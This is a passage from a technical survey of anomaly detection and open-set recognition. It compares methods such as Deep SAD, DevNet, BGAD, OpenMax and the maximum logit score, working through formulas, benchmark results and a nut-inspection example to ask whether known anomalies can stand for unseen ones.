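Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SAD on CIFAR-10 with one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The labelled anomalies came from one of the nine classes and made up 5% of the training set, while the test included anomalies from all nine. Averaged over all 90 pairs of normal and known anomalous class, AUROC was 60.9% for Deep SVDD, 63.5% for an ordinary classifier and 77.9% for Deep SAD. On small images of clothing, the classifier scored 76.8%, below the 89.2% of Deep SVDD, which used no labelled anomalies. Deep SAD scored 90.5%.

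The average slightly overstates performance on unseen classes because one of the nine test classes was known. The CIFAR-10 test classes are equal in size, so the overall AUROC is the mean of the AUROCs for the nine classes. Even if Deep SAD detected the known class perfectly, it must have averaged at least 75.1% on the other eight, about 14 points above Deep SVDD.

That gain is hard to reconcile with the claim that anomalies share nothing. If frogs and trucks had nothing in common except not being airplanes, pushing frogs away from the centre shouldn't help the network detect trucks. A defender of the claim could reply that the frogs improve the network's description of airplanes. For example, a network that groups airplanes by their blue background will have to find a more distinctive feature if a known anomaly has the same background. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

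Deep SAD also did better with more varied known anomalies. In a version of the test where 10% of the supposedly normal training images were actually anomalies, its AUROC rose from 71.8% with one known anomaly class to 80.4% with five, at the same total number of labels. With enough varied outliers, Deep SAD loses its advantage over a classifier. In Ruff and colleagues' 2021 experiments with web images as outliers, it reached 94.5% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the binary classifier. The case for building on normal data is therefore strongest when the known anomalies are few or all of one kind, as they are at the nut factory.

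Engineers still use Deep SAD when labelled faults are scarce. For example, *Multimodal Learning for Arcing Detection in Pantograph-Catenary Systems* (2026) builds on it to detect electrical arcs between a train's current collector and the overhead wire.

### Learning scores directly

DevNet (deviation network), from 2019, gives known anomalies more influence. It trains a network to output an anomaly score without first building a description of normal data. Liang and colleagues explain that its loss compares each score with reference scores from a Gaussian distribution, pushing the scores of normal examples close to the reference average and those of labelled anomalies far from it.

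Suppose the reference scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the loss requires anomalies to score at least 5. A good nut with a score of 0.3 has a penalty of 0.3. A scratched nut with the same score has a penalty of 4.7, which falls to zero once its score reaches 5. This loss does not determine the score of a nut with a bad thread. If the network can meet both targets by detecting bright lines, the loss does not push it to learn anything else about good nuts.

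Ding and colleagues designed their detector, DRA, to reduce this dependence on known types. It learns separate representations of three kinds of abnormality:

- Seen anomalies are the labelled examples, such as the scratched nuts.
- Pseudo anomalies are artificial examples made for training.
- Latent residual anomalies are inputs whose features differ in unusual ways from those of normal examples.

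DRA's pseudo and residual parts are meant to catch unseen types of anomaly. A nut with a bad thread might not resemble a scratched nut or any artificial fault, but subtracting a good nut's features from those of the faulty nut could still leave an unusual residual. DRA therefore includes a comparison with normal data that DevNet lacks.

### A boundary that depends only on normal data

Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit Boundary Guided Semi-Push-Pull Contrastive Learning for Supervised Anomaly Detection*, went further and used only normal data to set the boundary. Their detector, BGAD, trains in two phases. It begins by fitting a normalizing flow to only the normal features from a pretrained image network. A normalizing flow is a model that converts complicated data into a Gaussian distribution and can compute an exact likelihood for each feature. BGAD then places the boundary at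 the log-likelihood that 99% of normal features exceed.

Known anomalies enter in the second phase. The loss pulls up normal features that fall below the boundary and pushes down anomalous features that aren't below it by at least a small margin. With rescaled log-likelihoods log p, a boundary b and a margin τ, the added loss is

$$\sum_{\text{normal}}\max(0,\;b-\log p)+\sum_{\text{anomalous}}\max(0,\;\log p-b+\tau)$$

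Suppose b is −0.3 and τ is 0.1. A normal feature at −0.35 has a penalty of 0.05, and one at −0.2 has none. For features from a scratch, one at −0.25 has a penalty of 0.15, and one at −0.6 has none, so training leaves it where it is. As in SSAD, a known anomaly has an effect only while the detector would accept or nearly accept it. This limits its influence but doesn't remove it, because the second phase still changes the network that computes the likelihoods.

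Yao and colleagues tested BGAD in Ding and colleagues' hard setting, with ten known anomalies of one kind. They compared it with NFAD, a version of the same network that uses only normal images and has no explicit boundary. The table gives AUROC, and the means are over the choice of known kind.

| Detector | Carpets, mean | Metal nuts, mean | Metal nuts, scratches known |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFAD (normal images only) | 99.8% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
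| DevNet | 84.7% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| DRA | 93.5% | 94.5% | 91.1% |
| BGAD | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

These results weaken the evidence that training on ten scratched nuts greatly helped DevNet detect other faults. DevNet scored 99.1% on metal nuts, compared with 73.7% for KDAD, a normal-only detector, but NFAD scored 100% without any scratched nuts. KDAD was a weak detector for this product, and the scratched nuts may have done little that a better model of good nuts couldn't do.

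DevNet and DRA use different networks from BGAD, so the fairest comparison is between BGAD and NFAD. There is almost no room for improvement on carpets and nuts, but three other products were harder. For these, Yao and colleagues also tried a version of BGAD with a conventional loss that pushes known anomalies far from normal data instead of just past the boundary.

| Product | Normal images only | Known anomalies pushed far away | Known anomalies pushed past the boundary |
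|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 94.1% | 86.8% | 98.8% |
| Screw | 88.5% | 82.3% | 94.7% |
| Transistor | 98.4% | 93.3% | 99.4% |

This result directly supports using known anomalies sparingly, because the same anomalies made the detector worse than the normal-only version when the loss pushed hard on them and better when it pushed gently. Yao and colleagues think that the harder push makes the network give high scores too readily, including to normal features. These results suggest that the benefit of labelled examples depends on the loss, whereas Ruff and colleagues concluded in 2019 that training with them should always be preferred when some are available. Ye and colleagues later found cases in which Deep SAD and DevNet made some anomalies harder to detect.

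BGAD also trains on artificial faults, made by cutting the damaged region out of a known anomaly, distorting it and pasting it onto a good product. Some of its advantage over NFAD may come from this extra variety rather than from the boundary, although that wouldn't explain why the harder push did so badly.

### Industrial parts in three dimensions

Liang and colleagues' 2026 detector for scanned parts, Open3D-AD, keeps two collections of features, one from normal parts and one from known and simulated defects. It measures a point's distance s_N to the nearest normal feature and its distance s_A to the nearest anomalous one, then combines them into a score:

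$$\alpha=(1-0.3\,s_A)\,s_N$$

The highest-scoring point determines the score of the whole part. In this formula, the score depends mainly on distance from normal data. A point with s_N of 1 scores 0.94 if it lies 0.2 from a known defect, and 0.70 if it lies 1.0 from one. An ordinary point with s_N of 0.1 scores below 0.1 in either case. However, an unfamiliar defect scores lower than a familiar one equally far from normal, which is the opposite of what a detector meant to find unseen types should do. The score would also become negative if s_A exceeded about 3.3.

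A scan of a defective part is mostly sound metal, with defects covering only 1.2% of the points on average. Many features in the anomalous collection would therefore look normal. Open3D-AD selects 2,000 candidates and removes the 1,000 closest to the normal features.

Liang and colleagues added the components one at a time and tested on defect types absent from training, with five labelled anomalies. The normal-only version had an AUROC of 83.08% for telling defective parts from good ones. Adding the known defects, along with a larger normal collection, raised this to 83.16%, and adding simulated defects raised it to 83.21%. Both gains are much smaller than the variation between runs. Removing the normal-looking features from the anomalous collection raised the AUROC to 84.39%, so filtering the defects helped more than adding them.

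The best adapted versions of DevNet and DRA scored 64.5% and 67.1% in the same test, far below even the normal-only version. Part of the gap may come from the features rather than the treatment of anomalies, because the adapted detectors used pretrained networks for three-dimensional data, while Open3D-AD used hand-designed measurements of surface shape. On another dataset, Real3D-AD, the adapted detectors scored close to chance, while Open3D-AD reached about 73%.

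### The cost on anomalies that are already known

The main criticism of modelling only normal data is that it wastes information about faults that have already occurred at a plant. A one-class method may classify a faint scratch as normal because it falls within the range of ordinary surface marks, even though an inspector could have supplied ten examples of the same kind of scratch. Görnitz and colleagues, who defend one-class methods as a foundation, accept this criticism. They note that detectors trained only on normal data often fail to reach the detection rates users need, and that a single missed attack can be enough to take over a computer system.

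Yao and colleagues argue that without anomalies in training, the scores of subtle faults overlap with those of unusual but sound products, so any threshold either misses faults or raises false alarms. Across the 15 products in MVTec AD, NFAD's average AUROC was 96.8% without training anomalies. Adding ten real anomalies per product to the training set raised it to 98.3%, and the complete BGAD method reached 99.3%. The faults in this test were of the same kinds as those in the training set.

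The benefit was larger for difficult faults. On a subset of hard kinds, NFAD scored 94.8%, while BGAD scored 98.4% when its training data included those kinds and 97.1% when it included only easier ones. Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore carried over to kinds absent from training, but the rest required examples of the hard faults.

How much a plant loses by ignoring its known faults depends on which normal-only detector it uses. In the same test with known kinds, BGAD beat NFAD by 2.5 points but the best normal-only method by only 0.4. Two normal-only methods, PatchCore and CFA, scored 98.8% and 98.9%, higher than DevNet (94.8%) and DRA (96.1%), which had examples of the faults.

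Relying on normal data also makes a detector more vulnerable to mistakes in that data. A factory that collects thousands of pictures of good nuts will probably include some faulty ones by accident, and the detector will be trained to treat those faults as normal. Ruff and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 by mixing hidden anomalies into the normal images. When these made up 20% of the unlabelled data, Deep SAD's AUROC fell from 77.9% to 68.5%. Deep SVDD's fell less, from 60.9% to 57.0%, but it started closer to the 50% expected from random guessing.

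## The case for classifiers that reject unknown classes

One-class methods treat all normal data as a single group. But a factory that makes hexagonal, square and wing nuts can label each nut by type, and a classifier trained on those labels has to learn what distinguishes the types. Many researchers in open-set recognition think this training provides most of what a detector needs. If the network has learned the known classes well, an input from an unknown class should stand out because it fits none of them. Examples of anomalies would then be useful at most, and perhaps unnecessary.

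An ordinary classifier can't reject anything, since it assigns every input to one of its classes. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formalized this problem. In the paper's example, a support vector machine separates dogs from frogs and birds with a flat boundary, and it labels a raccoon that falls on the dogs' side as a dog.

### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known examples open space. For a classifier f that outputs 1 when it recognises a class and 0 when it doesn't, they define open space risk as

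$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here O is the open space, and S_o is a large ball that contains both O and all the training examples of the class. The fraction is the share of the space labelled as the class that lies far from any example of the class.

Suppose a classifier uses only the width and height of a nut, and the hexagonal nuts in the training data fill an area of 4 units. A flat boundary might label 100 units within the ball as hexagonal. Of these, 96 are open space, so the risk is 96%. A closed curve drawn tightly around the nuts might label 5 units as hexagonal, of which 1 is open space, so the risk is 20%.

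A classifier could reduce this risk by recognising almost nothing, so Scheirer and colleagues minimise the sum of open space risk and the error on training data. Their method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane on the far side of the dogs and rejects the raccoon beyond it. But two planes can't enclose a region, so the space labelled "dog" still extends without limit in other directions.

Open space risk is defined by volume, with no assumption about where unknown classes lie, so a low risk doesn't guarantee that a classifier will reject them. A nut with a bad thread has the same width and height as a good one, so it isn't in open space, and even a classifier with no open space risk would accept it.

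### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) applied the idea to deep networks with OpenMax, a method that replaces the softmax step at the end of a trained classifier. OpenMax relies on the pattern of all the logits, called the activation vector. A photograph of a hammerhead shark produces a high logit for hammerheads, fairly high logits for other sharks and whales, and a low logit for baseballs. An unknown object may produce one high logit without the rest of the pattern.

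Preparing OpenMax takes two steps for each class:

1. Average the activation vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly. This gives the class's mean activation vector.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the mean, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.

The fitted curve turns the distance between a new input and the mean for class i into a probability p_i that the input is an outlier for that class. OpenMax then ranks the classes by logit and reduces the highest α of them. The class with rank i keeps a fraction ω_i of its logit v_i, and whatever the classes lose goes to a new "unknown" class, numbered 0:

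$$\omega_i=1-\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}\,p_i,\qquad \hat v_i=\omega_i v_i,\qquad \hat v_0=\sum_i v_i(1-\omega_i)$$

Softmax over the revised logits gives the final probabilities. OpenMax rejects the input if "unknown" comes first, or if the highest probability is below a threshold. (The formula follows the paper's explanation. The printed algorithm has 1 − p_i in place of p_i, which would penalise inputs for being close to the mean.)

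For example, a classifier of hexagonal, square and wing nuts, with α equal to 3, might give a washer logits of 6, 2 and 1. Ordinary softmax would then give "hexagonal" a probability of 98%. The mean activation vector for hexagonal nuts is (9, 4, 0), which is 3.74 from the washer's logits. If the Weibull curve starts at a distance of 2 and gives p = 0.95 at 3.74, the hexagonal logit is multiplied by 1 − ⅔ × 0.95 = 0.37 and falls to 2.2. If the washer is also a clear outlier for square nuts, with p = 1, the square logit loses a third and falls to 1.33. The third-ranked logit does not change. The amounts removed become the logit of the "unknown" class, 3.8 + 0.67 = 4.47, and softmax now gives "unknown" 85% and "hexagonal" 9%.

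A real hexagonal nut with logits of 8, 4 and 0 lies only 1 from the mean, so its top logit is unchanged. A third of its logit for "square" moves to "unknown", but the classifier still gives "hexagonal" a probability above 99%.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image network with 1,000 ImageNet classes. The test had 50,000 images from those classes, 15,000 from 360 other categories, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are unrecognizable to people but which the network classifies with high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Part of that gain came from the fooling images, which are very far anomalies. Their proposed procedure for choosing settings also uses sample images from unknown classes, so OpenMax does not entirely avoid the need for example anomalies.

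They also prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, but only in the space of activation vectors. An unknown object's activation vector can still be close to those of a known class, and they expect OpenMax to miss classes that are fine-grained variants of known ones, such as a new species of shark. Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022), in *MetaMax*, later model the activations directly, without the class means or distances that OpenMax uses, and report better results than OpenMax.

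### Training with some of the unknown classes

OpenMax leaves the network's features unchanged. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, changed them by training with examples of unknown classes. They divided everything outside the known classes into "known unknowns", which are available in training, and "unknown unknowns", which appear only when the classifier is in use. The second group corresponds to unseen anomaly types.

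The usual way to use known unknowns is to add a background class for them. Dhamija and colleagues object that this forces every unknown into one region of the feature space, even when it resembles a known class. Their entropic open-set loss, J_E, keeps the ordinary loss for known classes and gives known unknowns the same penalty that Hendrycks and colleagues used for outlier exposure that year, which favours equal probabilities for all known classes. The objectosphere loss, J_R, goes further and also controls the length of the feature vector φ(x) that feeds the logits:

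$$J_R(x)=J_E(x)+\lambda\begin{cases}\max(\xi-\|\phi(x)\|,\,0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is known}\\[2pt] \|\phi(x)\|^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a known unknown}\end{cases}$$

With ξ set to 50 and λ to 1, a good nut whose features have length 44 adds a penalty of 36, and one with length 60 adds nothing. A photograph of a dog whose features have length 6 also adds 36, and its penalty disappears only at length zero. In a network whose logits have no constant terms, features of length zero make all the logits zero and the probabilities equal. Without the extra term, an unknown could also get equal probabilities from long features that favour no class, and a small change to the input might produce a confident answer.

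In one experiment, the known classes were handwritten digits and the known unknowns were handwritten Latin letters. The test data included Devanagari characters, which the network had not seen in training. After ordinary training, the average feature length was 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for Devanagari. After training with the objectosphere loss, the averages were 76.8 and 2.2, so training the network to shrink the features of Latin letters towards zero also shrank those of an unseen script.

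The table shows the share of known images that each network classified correctly when the threshold let through 1% of the unseen unknowns. In the lower two rows, the known unknowns were half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100.

| Known classes | Unseen unknowns | Ordinary softmax | Background class | Entropic loss | Objectosphere loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
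| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rest of CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% |

Training on some unknowns helped with others, but much less for photographs than for characters. On house numbers, the entropic loss did worse than training with no unknowns. Multiplying the softmax probability by the feature length improved the objectosphere results in the lower two rows to 43.3% and 54.5%.

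The choice of training unknowns also mattered. Training on letters helped the digit classifier reject photographs, but Dhamija and colleagues found that training on photographs did not help it reject letters, which look far more like digits.

### Closed-set accuracy and the maximum logit

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked whether any of this machinery was necessary. They train an ordinary classifier without unknowns and score each input by its highest logit, which they call the maximum logit score. A low score indicates an unknown class. They claim that classifiers with higher closed-set accuracy, meaning accuracy on the known classes, are better at rejecting unknown ones.

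Across three training methods and the standard small datasets, the correlation between accuracy and open-set AUROC was 0.95. Some of that probably comes from differences in difficulty between the datasets, because handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from other digits, while small ImageNet pictures are hard on both counts. Evidence from a single dataset is more convincing. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on 20 Tiny ImageNet classes and tested it on 180 others. Longer training, stronger image distortions and softened labels raised accuracy from 64.3% to 84.2% and AUROC from 69.6% to 83.0%. Earlier papers had reported an AUROC of 57.7% for an ordinary classifier used as a baseline, but they had trained it for only 30 passes through the data.

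With the better training, the maximum logit score beat the best published method on four of six benchmarks. One rival, ARPL+CS, generates artificial examples to stand in for unknown classes. With the same training improvements, its average AUROC differed from the plain classifier's by 0.03 points, so the artificial examples evidently added very little beyond what better classification could provide.

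On ImageNet, the correlation across different network designs was 0.88 for unknown classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for those that didn't. Within one family of networks it was at least 0.99.

Vaze and colleagues' explanation rests partly on calibration, meaning that a network's confidence matches how often it is right. More accurate networks should be better calibrated, and therefore less confident about things they can't classify. However, calibration concerns inputs like the training data. A network could be perfectly calibrated on the three models of nut it was trained on and still confidently classify a washer as one of them.

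### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues also doubted the benchmarks. In one standard test, a network learns to classify images of airplanes, cars, ships and trucks and then has to reject images of bees and babies. It could succeed by detecting differences in colour or texture without learning anything about kinds of vehicle.

Their Semantic Shift Benchmark uses datasets whose classes differ in only one way, such as bird species, car model or aircraft type. For the bird dataset, they compared classes on 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape, and sorted the unknown species by how closely they resembled a known one. For ImageNet, they chose 1,000 near and 1,000 far classes by their distance from the known classes in its category tree.

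The maximum logit score had an AUROC of 88.3% on the easier unknown birds and 79.3% on the harder ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 78.7% and 72.8%. Resemblance to the known classes mattered much more than the number of unknown classes, since going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unknown classes lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Scheirer and colleagues had measured a problem's difficulty by its "openness", which depends only on the number of classes.

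These scores are too low for a detector to work alone. They also show that the approach is weakest on new classes that closely resemble old ones, which networks tend to accept with high confidence. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this tendency the "familiarity trap". Averages can hide further weaknesses, since *GHOST* (2025) reports that open-set performance varies dramatically from one known class to another. A plant's detector might therefore work for strange objects resembling wing nuts but fail for those resembling hexagonal nuts.

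### Why feature magnitude carries the signal

The logit for a class is the product of its weight vector w_c and the features φ(x), so longer features generally mean larger logits. The ordinary classification loss for an image of class c is

$$-w_c\cdot\phi(x)+\log\sum_{j}e^{w_j\cdot\phi(x)}$$

Suppose an image has logits of 2, 1 and 0. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41, and doubling the length of the features reduces it to 0.14. If the second class is correct, the network is wrong, and doubling the length raises the loss from 1.41 to 2.14. Training therefore lengthens the features of easy images and shortens those of hard ones. Vaze and colleagues observed this during training, and found that the features of images from unknown classes stayed short, like those of hard images. Softmax discards much of this information, for the same reason that it hides differences in energy,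 so they score the raw logits.

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, explain why unknown objects produce short features. A network learns detectors for patterns such as wheels or fur, and an unknown object activates fewer of them. In their CIFAR-10 test, images of known classes activated about ten features above a chosen level, and images of unknown classes about six. To find out which features mattered, they blurred the main object in each image and recorded what changed. Almost all the variation in novelty scores came from features that normally respond to a known object but had failed to respond. They conclude that the maximum logit detects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

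The signal depends on how the network is trained. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, compared many scores, including on networks trained with outlier exposure, and found that those sensitive to feature length were the most reliable. Their tests of Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and seems to reduce feature length, show that a more accurate classifier can be considerably worse at detecting some anomalies. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the AUROC of the maximum logit on six outside datasets fell from 94.4% to 86.6%. The AUROC hardly changed on unknown classes drawn from similar pictures.

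Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy and detection were positively related on small datasets but negatively related on large ones. This seems at odds with the positive correlation that Vaze and colleagues found on ImageNet, although the two studies compared different methods and different kinds of anomaly.

### Anomalies in features the classifier ignores

A classifier only has to learn features that separate its known classes. A network can sort nuts perfectly into hexagonal, square and wing nuts from their outlines alone, so its training doesn't require it to use the thread. A hexagonal nut with a bad thread still has a hexagonal outline, so its logit for that class is high and the detector accepts it. Training the classifier to distinguish the shapes more accurately wouldn't change this.

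Dietterich and Guyer compare this limit to an experiment from 1970 in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines. The cats were later almost blind to lines in the other direction. Perhaps networks, too, can only detect variation that was present in training.

The same reasoning predicts other failures. If a picture contains a familiar object and a new one, the familiar object produces a high logit and the new one goes unnoticed, so a stray bolt lying beside a good nut would pass. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects in a picture first and scoring each separately. Hiding a familiar object should cause false alarms. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects in their test images, AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

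Open-set recognition was designed for new classes, but the plant needs to detect damaged nuts of known models, which is a different problem. One-class methods have some advantage here, since they don't discard a feature just because it is the same in every known class. If every good nut has the same thread, a description of good nuts can include that thread.

### Broader training as a remedy

A natural response is to train the network on many more classes than the known ones, so that it has features for things it wasn't asked to sort. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with ten known CIFAR-100 classes and ten unknown ones. Training on the known classes alone gave an AUROC of 75.7%. Adding 80 other classes to the training raised it to 88.6%, although the score still used only the logits of the original ten. The network learned the extra images as labelled classes, whereas outlier exposure would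 have used them as examples of what to reject. Many features became more specialised, but images of unknown classes still activated fewer of them than images of known classes did, so the detector still relied on the absence of familiar features.

Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025) also attribute part of the problem to the features. They argue that most open-set methods train the feature extractor and classifier together, which often produces features that adapt poorly to unknown data.

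Results from large pretrained networks are harder to interpret because, as with CLIP, their training data may include the classes used as unknowns in a test. In Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, a vision transformer rejected unknown classes better than its accuracy would predict. But it had already seen some of those classes, because it was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that contained them.

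Factory images are a better test of the reply, since web pictures are unlikely to include many examples of a particular fault. CLIP without fine-tuning did little better than chance on factory images, so broad pretraining had not given it a usable score for damage to industrial parts.

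## The case that no sample of anomalies can stand for all others

A detector may miss a nut with a bad thread even if it was trained on ten scratched nuts or a million web photographs, or built on a broadly pretrained network. The theoretical objection to every approach so far is that none can rule out such failures without assuming something about future anomalies. The objection has three premises: future anomalies may lie anywhere that normal data do not, training constrains a detector only where there is training data, and none of that data comes from the future kinds. If all three hold, a detector may still catch a new kind of fault, but its training does not guarantee it.

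### What a classifier learns from outliers

Let p(x) be the density of normal data, q(x) the density of the outliers used in training, and π the share of training examples that are normal. A binary classifier gives each input x a probability g(x) of being normal. With cross-entropy as the loss, an input x contributes

$$-\pi\,p(x)\log g(x)-(1-\pi)\,q(x)\log\big(1-g(x)\big)$$

to the expected loss. Setting the derivative with respect to g(x) to zero gives the best possible prediction:

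$$g(x)=\frac{\pi\,p(x)}{\pi\,p(x)+(1-\pi)\,q(x)}$$

In terms of log odds, this is

$$\log\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}=\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}+\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The last term is the same for every input, so it moves the threshold but not the ranking. A flexible classifier with enough data therefore ranks inputs by the ratio of the two densities. The choice of outliers determines q, and therefore what the detector will count as anomalous.

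Where p and q are both zero, the loss is zero whatever value g takes, so the detector's output there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate from what it learned elsewhere.

### An example with one measurement

Suppose a gauge measures the width x of each nut, on a scale where good nuts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1). The known anomalies are oversized nuts with distribution N(4,1), and both groups have equal weight in training. The log ratio is

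$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=-\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{(x-4)^2}{2}=8-4x$$

This is zero at x = 2, so the classifier flags anything wider. It catches 98% of oversized nuts and raises a false alarm on 2% of good ones.

Then a machine starts producing undersized nuts with widths around −4. At x = −4 the log ratio is +24, or odds of about 26 billion to one that the nut is normal. An average good nut scores +8, so the detector treats the undersized nut as more normal than a typical good one. This happens because the classifier compares only good and oversized nuts, and a width of −4, though rare among good nuts, is far rarer among oversized ones.

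Now suppose the engineers train instead on broad outliers with distribution N(0,25), which has a standard deviation of 5 and covers both sides. The log ratio becomes

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\log 5-\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{x^2}{50}\approx 1.61-0.48x^2$$

The boundaries are now at about ±1.83, and the detector catches the undersized nut. A positive score in the table means the detector accepts the nut.

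| Nut | Width x | Score with oversized nuts as outliers | Score with broad outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical good nut | 0 | +8 | +1.6 |
| Oversized | 4 | −8 | −6.1 |
| Undersized | −4 | +24 | −6.1 |
| Bad thread, correct width | 0 | +8 | +1.6 |

When the threshold is adjusted so that both detectors have the same false-alarm rate on good nuts, the detector trained on broad outliers catches slightly fewer oversized nuts, 96% instead of 98%. But it also catches 96% of undersized nuts, while the other detector catches almost none.

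Both detectors miss the nut with a bad thread. It has the same width as a good nut, and both scores depend only on width, so changing the outliers can't help. The plant would need to measure something else.

The example uses exact densities, which nobody has in practice. A training set of 10,000 good nuts and a similar number of oversized ones would usually contain none narrower than −4. A classifier with a single cut-off and one that accepts only a bounded range of widths could fit this training set equally well, but the first would accept the undersized nut and the second could reject it. The hypersphere classifier in Ruff and colleagues' experiments has this kind of bounded region, so it includes an assumption about anomalies before it is trained on any outliers.

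### Choosing a reference for normality

*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) makes the choice of outliers part of the definition of an anomaly. It starts from the common idea that anomalies are not concentrated. Concentration must be measured relative to something, so the paper introduces a reference distribution μ and defines h(x) as the density of the observed data relative to μ. An input is anomalous if h(x) is at or below a threshold ρ.

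They then show that finding these inputs is equivalent to a classification problem. The observed data form one class, with weight 1/(1 + ρ), and samples from μ form the other, with weight ρ/(1 + ρ). The best classifier accepts exactly the inputs where h(x) is above ρ. With N(0,25) as the reference, ρ = 1 gives the equal weights and the boundaries of ±1.83 above. Lowering ρ to 0.1 reduces the weight of the samples from μ to 1/11 and moves the boundaries to about ±2.85, which cuts false alarms from 6.7% of good nuts to 0.4%.

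This result justifies the old practice of adding artificial outliers to a dataset and training an ordinary classifier. But Steinwart and colleagues stress that the justification holds only if the artificial examples come from μ and the classifier gives them the right weight. Other ways of generating them may produce a bad detector.

Engineers can also use the framework to compare detectors without labelled anomalies. For a given rate of alarms on observed data, the better detector accepts less of the reference distribution. Steinwart and colleagues compared four methods this way on 16 months of network traffic from one computer, using a uniform distribution as the reference. Their classifier and a mixture of Gaussians did better than a one-class support vector machine at nearly all thresholds. However, the comparison measured how much of the uniform distribution each detector accepted, not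 how many attacks it caught. The researchers would have preferred a reference that captured anomalous behaviour, but most of the rival methods could not use one. To separate intrusions from normal traffic without labels, they write, the user has to guess μ and ρ from prior knowledge.

A method that trains on normal data alone may still assume a particular kind of anomaly. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ranking inputs by their density under normal data is equivalent to separating normal data from uniform noise. This is because the noise has the same density everywhere, so dividing by it doesn't change the ranking. A detector that can tell photographs of animals from random pixels may not be able to tell them from other photographs. The researchers see the equivalence as further evidence of why density models do badly on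 images. One such model gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs it was trained on.

### What outlier-trained detectors estimate

Bitterwolf and colleagues also worked out what several methods would learn with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Write P(in|x) for the probability that x is normal rather than an outlier, which is the quantity g(x) above. The energy loss of Liu, Owens and colleagues leads to a score that ranks inputs exactly by P(in|x), so in the ideal case it is no different from a binary classifier. Outlier exposure leads to a different score. With K classes, the classifier's confidence is

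$$P(\text{in}|x)\left[\max_y P(y|x,\text{in})-\frac{1}{K}\right]+\frac{1}{K}$$

Here P(y|x,in) is the probability of class y if the input is normal. Suppose a classifier for three kinds of nut is given two pictures. The first has a P(in|x) of 0.9, but its most likely class has a probability of 0.5, so its confidence is 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.33) + 0.33 = 0.48. The second has a P(in|x) of 0.6, but if it shows a good nut, that nut is certainly hexagonal, so its confidence is 0.6 × (1 − 0.33) + 0.33 = 0.73. Outlier exposure therefore scores the second picture as more normal, although it looks more like the training outliers.

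The class labels supply some information that doesn't depend on the choice of outliers, which helps when the training outliers are unlike the anomalies that appear in use. The labels don't help with faults in features that the classifier ignores, such as a bad thread.

Their experiments show how much the choice of outliers can matter. They used CIFAR-100 as normal data and OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as outliers. The table gives the share of anomalies that each detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of normal data. Lower is better, and random guessing would accept 95% of anomalies.

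| Anomalies in the test | Classifier without outliers | Binary classifier | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from OpenImages | 80.8% | 0.02% | 1.3% |
| House numbers | 75.5% | 14.3% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 80.6% | 96.5% | 84.6% |

The binary classifier was almost perfect on new images from its own outlier source and did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10. This would follow from the density ratio if CIFAR-10 photographs look more like CIFAR-100 than like OpenImages. Outlier exposure also did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 than the classifier trained without outliers. But the binary classifier did much better than outlier exposure on house numbers, so depending heavily on the outliers is not always a disadvantage.

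The house-number result also counts against the premise that training constrains a detector only where it has data. Training on OpenImages, which is mostly ordinary photographs, helped with cropped house numbers. People who favour varied outliers reject the premise because networks reuse features and so carry what they learn from one region into another. The derivation doesn't rule this out, since Bitterwolf and colleagues note that their equivalences describe the limit of unlimited data and that real networks have biases. But a bias that helps with house numbers may hurt with other anomalies, and Ye and colleagues' work on "relative scoring bias" concerns cases where known anomalies shift a detector's scores in the wrong direction.

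### When detection is not learnable

A stronger version of the objection concerns whether any training method could offer a guarantee. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the results of Fang's *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). In their setting, a method is trained only on normal data and then tested on a mixture of normal data and anomalies. They call detection learnable if some method's error approaches the best achievable error as the number of normal examples grows, at a common rate for every combination of normal data and anomalies under consideration.

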